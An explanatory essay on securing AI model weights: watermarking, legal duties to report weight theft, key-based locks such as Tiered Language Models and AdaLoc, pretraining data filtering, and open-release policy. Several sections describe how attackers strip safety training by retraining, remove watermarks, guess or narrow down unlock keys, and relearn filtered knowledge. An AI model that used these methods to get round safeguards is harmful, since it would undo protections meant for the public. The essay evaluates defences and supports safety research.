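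Some experiments suggest that identifying marks can survive changes to a model's weights. Uchida and colleagues, in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), put a mark into small image-recognition models. It survived fine-tuning and remained intact after they deleted 65% of the model's parameters. Xu and colleagues, in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), trained language models to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, and the models generally still gave that reply after later fine-tuning. A secret prompt lets the developer test a suspicious service through its API without obtaining the weights.

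Watermarks in a model's weights survive ordinary use more easily than deliberate removal. In 2019, Wang and Kerschbaum showed that Uchida's method left a statistical trace in the weights, which let them detect the watermark and overwrite it. A thief can also get rid of a watermark in the weights by training a new model on the stolen model's answers. I expect watermarks to catch a careless employee more often than an intelligence service, which has the skill to remove them and no reason to publish its copy.

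A mark also identifies only the copy. Mistral could use it to learn which customer had lost the file, but the customer would need its own access logs to find the employee. Even so, partners who know that each copy is different have a good reason to guard theirs. Researchers are also working on weights that need a key to run, which would make a stolen file less useful.

### What the law requires after a theft

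California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone. This threshold is strange, because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt. The law does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

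New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version that legislators first passed also covered a theft of weights that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The governor and legislators then agreed on changes that brought the law closer to California's. The Frontier Act, which also covers unauthorised access to weights, is still a bill in Congress.

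The EU asks more of companies that signed the safety chapter of its Code of Practice. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta didn't sign, so it has only the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by harms such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

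OpenAI's handling of a 2023 breach suggests that companies may keep such incidents private when they can choose whether to report them. A hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that executives told employees and the board but neither the public nor the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual, and no customer data was involved. California's law would probably not require OpenAI to report the same breach today, since the hacker took no weights and injured nobody.

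All of these deadlines start only when the developer finds out. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

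## Locks built into the weights

Most of the protections described so far run on a provider's servers, so they don't protect a model file that the developer has published or lost. Safety training is in the weights and stays with the file, but retraining removes it easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings of each attack. They excluded results where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a harmful model that is no longer capable is not much of a threat. On a scale from 0 (refuses) to 1 (answers a harmful request fully and convincingly), every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had hardened against tampering.

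Researchers have therefore tried two other ideas. One is to make some or all of the file's abilities depend on a secret key. The other is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the file.

### One file, two models

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Tiered Language Models*. The developer publishes one file, and anyone who loads it normally gets a *public configuration*, which is an ordinary language model. Someone with the key can rearrange about 5% of the weights, without changing their values, to get a *private configuration* with extra abilities.

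The key only lists which pieces change places. One entry might swap a neuron in layer 3 with a neuron in layer 17, along with the weights that connect each to its neighbours. Other entries swap attention heads, the parts that let a model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one.

Shuffling a finished model's weights this way would break it, so the developer has to train both configurations from the start. *S* is the movable 5% of the weights, and *R* is the rest.

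1. **Joint pretraining.** Both configurations learn from the same public text. Training adjusts *S* only to reduce the private configuration's errors, and adjusts *R* to reduce both configurations' errors, with equal weight. The public configuration cannot change *S* to suit itself, so it learns to rely on *R*.
2. **Private fine-tuning.** The developer freezes *R* and trains *S* on the restricted data, using the private configuration. The aim is to minimise *L*(private) + β × KL(public before ‖ public now).

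The first term is the ordinary error in predicting the next word of the restricted data. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the public configuration's word probabilities have moved since pretraining. A larger β protects the public model's behaviour more strongly.

El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights):

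| Restricted ability | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, from 4 billion tokens of text | 650 million | Errors on Spanish fell steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| Reciting 400 invented biographies | 180 million | All 400 correct | None correct |

Another AI model judged the answers to produce the win rates. The two rates start equal and add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two configurations with each other. If so, the private configuration's 85% is a win rate against a weak baseline, a model with no instruction training.

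The method adds about 5% to the computation needed for training, because the private configuration is trained only once every 20 steps. The 180-million-parameter model also needed roughly 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality. In another test, three keys unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each access level included the ones below it, and the public model barely changed.

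### Trying to get in without the key

El Feghali and colleagues ran all of their attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. In one, the attacker retrained the public configuration on half of the biographies. After 100 passes, the model could recite those 200 and none of the others. A model that had never seen any biographies did exactly the same when retrained this way, so the hidden copies did not help the attacker. This improves on earlier designs that hid abilities behind a password in the prompt, which attackers could defeat with a small number of examples.

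However, invented biographies are unrelated to one another, whereas the facts of virology are connected. An attacker who retrained the public configuration on ordinary textbooks might therefore relearn much of a restricted subject without the key. The key protects the developer's private training but may not block access to the subject.

Partial keys were useless until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps right, and then accuracy rose steeply. El Feghali and colleagues compare this to a cryptographic secret, which seems too generous, because a real encryption key that is 95% right decrypts nothing. Here, an attacker with 95% of the swaps right could see each further correct guess improve the results. The private configuration also has to be good at ordinary English, so an attacker could probably check guesses without any restricted data.

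Guessing the key at random is hopeless because even the smallest model's key holds about 48,000 bits of information, compared with 256 for a strong encryption key. But an attacker might find a shortcut, because private fine-tuning leaves traces in the size of the weights. A simple detector identified the movable weights with an F1 score of about 54% (100% would mean that it found all of them with no false alarms). This did not reveal how to rearrange them, but it narrows the search. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security and say that they have not tested a more structured search.

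### AdaLoc: a model that fails without its key

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, which locks the whole model. In each layer, AdaLoc ranks the neurons by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%. The positions and values of those weights become the key, and zeros replace the weights in the published or shared file. Putting the values back restores the model.

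Earlier locks of this kind tended to break when the owner updated the model, because retraining the other weights made up for the missing key weights. AdaLoc uses 5% of the weights as the key, freezes the rest, and limits all later training to the key. The owner can then update a customer's model by sending a new key instead of the whole model.

Wang and colleagues took an image-recognition model trained on handwritten digits, adapted it to other image sets, and measured its accuracy:

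| Image set | Random guessing | AdaLoc with key | AdaLoc without key | Three older locks without key | AdaLoc after an attacker's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 82–90% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 91.3% | 10.0% | 80–93% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 88.9% | 1.0% | 76–87% | 6.1% |

The attacker in the last column had 20% of the training data. Honest users sometimes lose accuracy because only 5% of the weights can be trained. On one set of tweets, a language model scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full retraining.

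The paper also includes a theorem that removing the largest share α of the weights from each of *L* layers multiplies a bound on the variance of the model's output by at most (1 − α)^*L*. For α = 5% and 12 layers, this factor is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, and halving the variance would hardly make a model useless. The measured collapse is much deeper, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

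The tests don't cover an attack that uses public weights. Many of the models started from weights that anyone can download, and AdaLoc leaves 95% of the weights unchanged. A thief could presumably restore the rest from the public original and get a working model, though without the owner's later training. This wouldn't work against a model whose weights had never been public.

A file locked with AdaLoc is useless to the public, so AdaLoc suits a developer that must give copies to partners and fears that one will leak. Tiered Language Models are better suited to open release.

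### Nobody can change the locks

El Feghali and colleagues present the small size of their keys as an advantage. The key for a model with 200 billion parameters would be about 550 kilobytes, some 7,000 times smaller than an adapter (a set of extra weights) that added the same abilities. But the small size also makes the key easy to steal. If a developer limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy out the key in under six seconds. An AdaLoc key for a model of that size would be about 20 gigabytes and would take more than two days.

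Everyone approved for a given tier has to share one key, because each key uses up its own 5% of the weights and a developer would soon run out. If 100 laboratories hold the key and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance that it leaks within a year is 63%. The laboratories' copies of the key are identical, so the developer can't tell which laboratory leaked it, and the leaked key opens every copy of the model that anyone has downloaded. Releasing a new version with a new key doesn't protect those copies.

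AdaLoc has a similar problem with former customers. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the key after each update, but an old key still restores the old version because the rest of the file stays the same. A customer whose contract ends therefore loses only the later improvements.

Someone who attacks Claude Fable's classifiers risks losing their account, and Anthropic can retrain the classifiers afterwards. With downloaded weights, an attacker can try in private as often as their computing budget allows, and can come back in two years with better tools. A developer would therefore have to be confident that the lock will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet.

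The experiments are too limited to show that these locks would work in frontier models. AdaLoc's tests covered models that classify images and text, not models that generate text. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be about 1,500 times the size of the larger Tiered Language Model, and El Feghali and colleagues warn that larger models may leak in new ways.

### Leaving the knowledge out

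If a model never learned dangerous knowledge, a leaked key can't unlock it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. They flagged suspicious documents by keyword, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, with no measurable loss of general knowledge.

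The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those other methods but did not affect the filtered models.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its related tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, which would stop a hobbyist but not a government.

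Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Adding a method that disrupts such answers helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Filtering seems to work for specific facts that appear in a small part of the training text, but much less well for general tendencies such as being abusive.

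#### Removable modules

Keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject also withholds that knowledge from vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that is meant to avoid this. The model has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep it for approved users of a hosted version.

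Roland and colleagues measure what remains as the fraction of normal training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it removed, close to the 0.99 and 0.65 of models trained on filtered data. A score of 0.61 is clearly worse than normal, but it still reflects considerable knowledge of the removed topic.

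GRAM's main advantage is that one training run produced five versions of a model, which would otherwise have taken five runs. It also handled missing labels better than filtering. With only half of the data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

Removal worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents, found the same trend up to about 7 billion. However, the paper warns that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. Frontier models are much better at learning from a prompt than the models tested, so I would not assume the trend continues far beyond the sizes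 tested.

GRAM has faced a much weaker attack than the *Deep Ignorance* models. Its testers retrained it on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many, and they expect that a larger attack would recover some of what they removed. They also accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate dangerous skills from useful ones where the two overlap. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for virology, because a model that is good at fixing software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

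Of these methods, filtering has the best evidence, at least for factual subjects like biology, but its inventors ran the tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers defeat the protections in several hundred.

### Who should be able to download a model?

As none of these locks is reliable yet, a developer still has to decide whether to publish a powerful model at all.

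Open weights help protect privacy, since a hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and they allow independent checks such as the tests by Hossain and colleagues. They also make users less dependent on a few providers, and on governments that might cut them off as the US export order did in June. There is less evidence of economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI.

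The case against releasing weights is that nobody can take a release back, and one developer's release easily undoes another's caution. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because of the risk that it could help people make weapons. By July an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks, although general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons. Özcan and colleagues conclude that the industry needs common standards, which seems right, though some people would conclude that holding a model back is pointless.

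Toh and Jain would settle the question by tier in their proposal of September 2026. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings decides:

*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*field, *T*use and safety)

A fairly weak model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore end up in the top tier. Bottom-tier weights would be open, while top-tier weights would never be available for public download. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. They acknowledge that this concentrates the strongest AI in fewer hands. The proposal also describes the top tier as "at or near the frontier". The frontier moves every few months, so it is unclear whether a dangerous model would become downloadable once stronger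 ones appeared.

As a middle course, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only researchers with verified credentials download models that are risky but scientifically valuable, much as biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank vet the scientists who use their records. However, Meta vetted the people who received LLaMA, and the model still leaked.

Licence terms add little protection, as the alleged military use of Meta's models suggests. A developer can enforce a licence against a company it can identify and sue, but someone who gets a copy of the file from another user has probably never agreed to the licence, and the model runs anyway.

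Özcan and colleagues also propose *sandboxes*, where researchers can experiment on a model but can't copy its weights. This is the more convincing option for a dangerous model, because the developer can still end a researcher's access. But researchers lose the independence that makes open weights attractive, and the developer has to pay for the computers and staff.

Any such scheme binds only the developers that join it. Toh and Jain accept that some will publish regardless, and hope to make the release of frontier weights rarer and more expensive. Much depends on China, where companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published most of their models. Özcan and colleagues note that the Chinese government might one day restrict such releases to protect its strategic interests.
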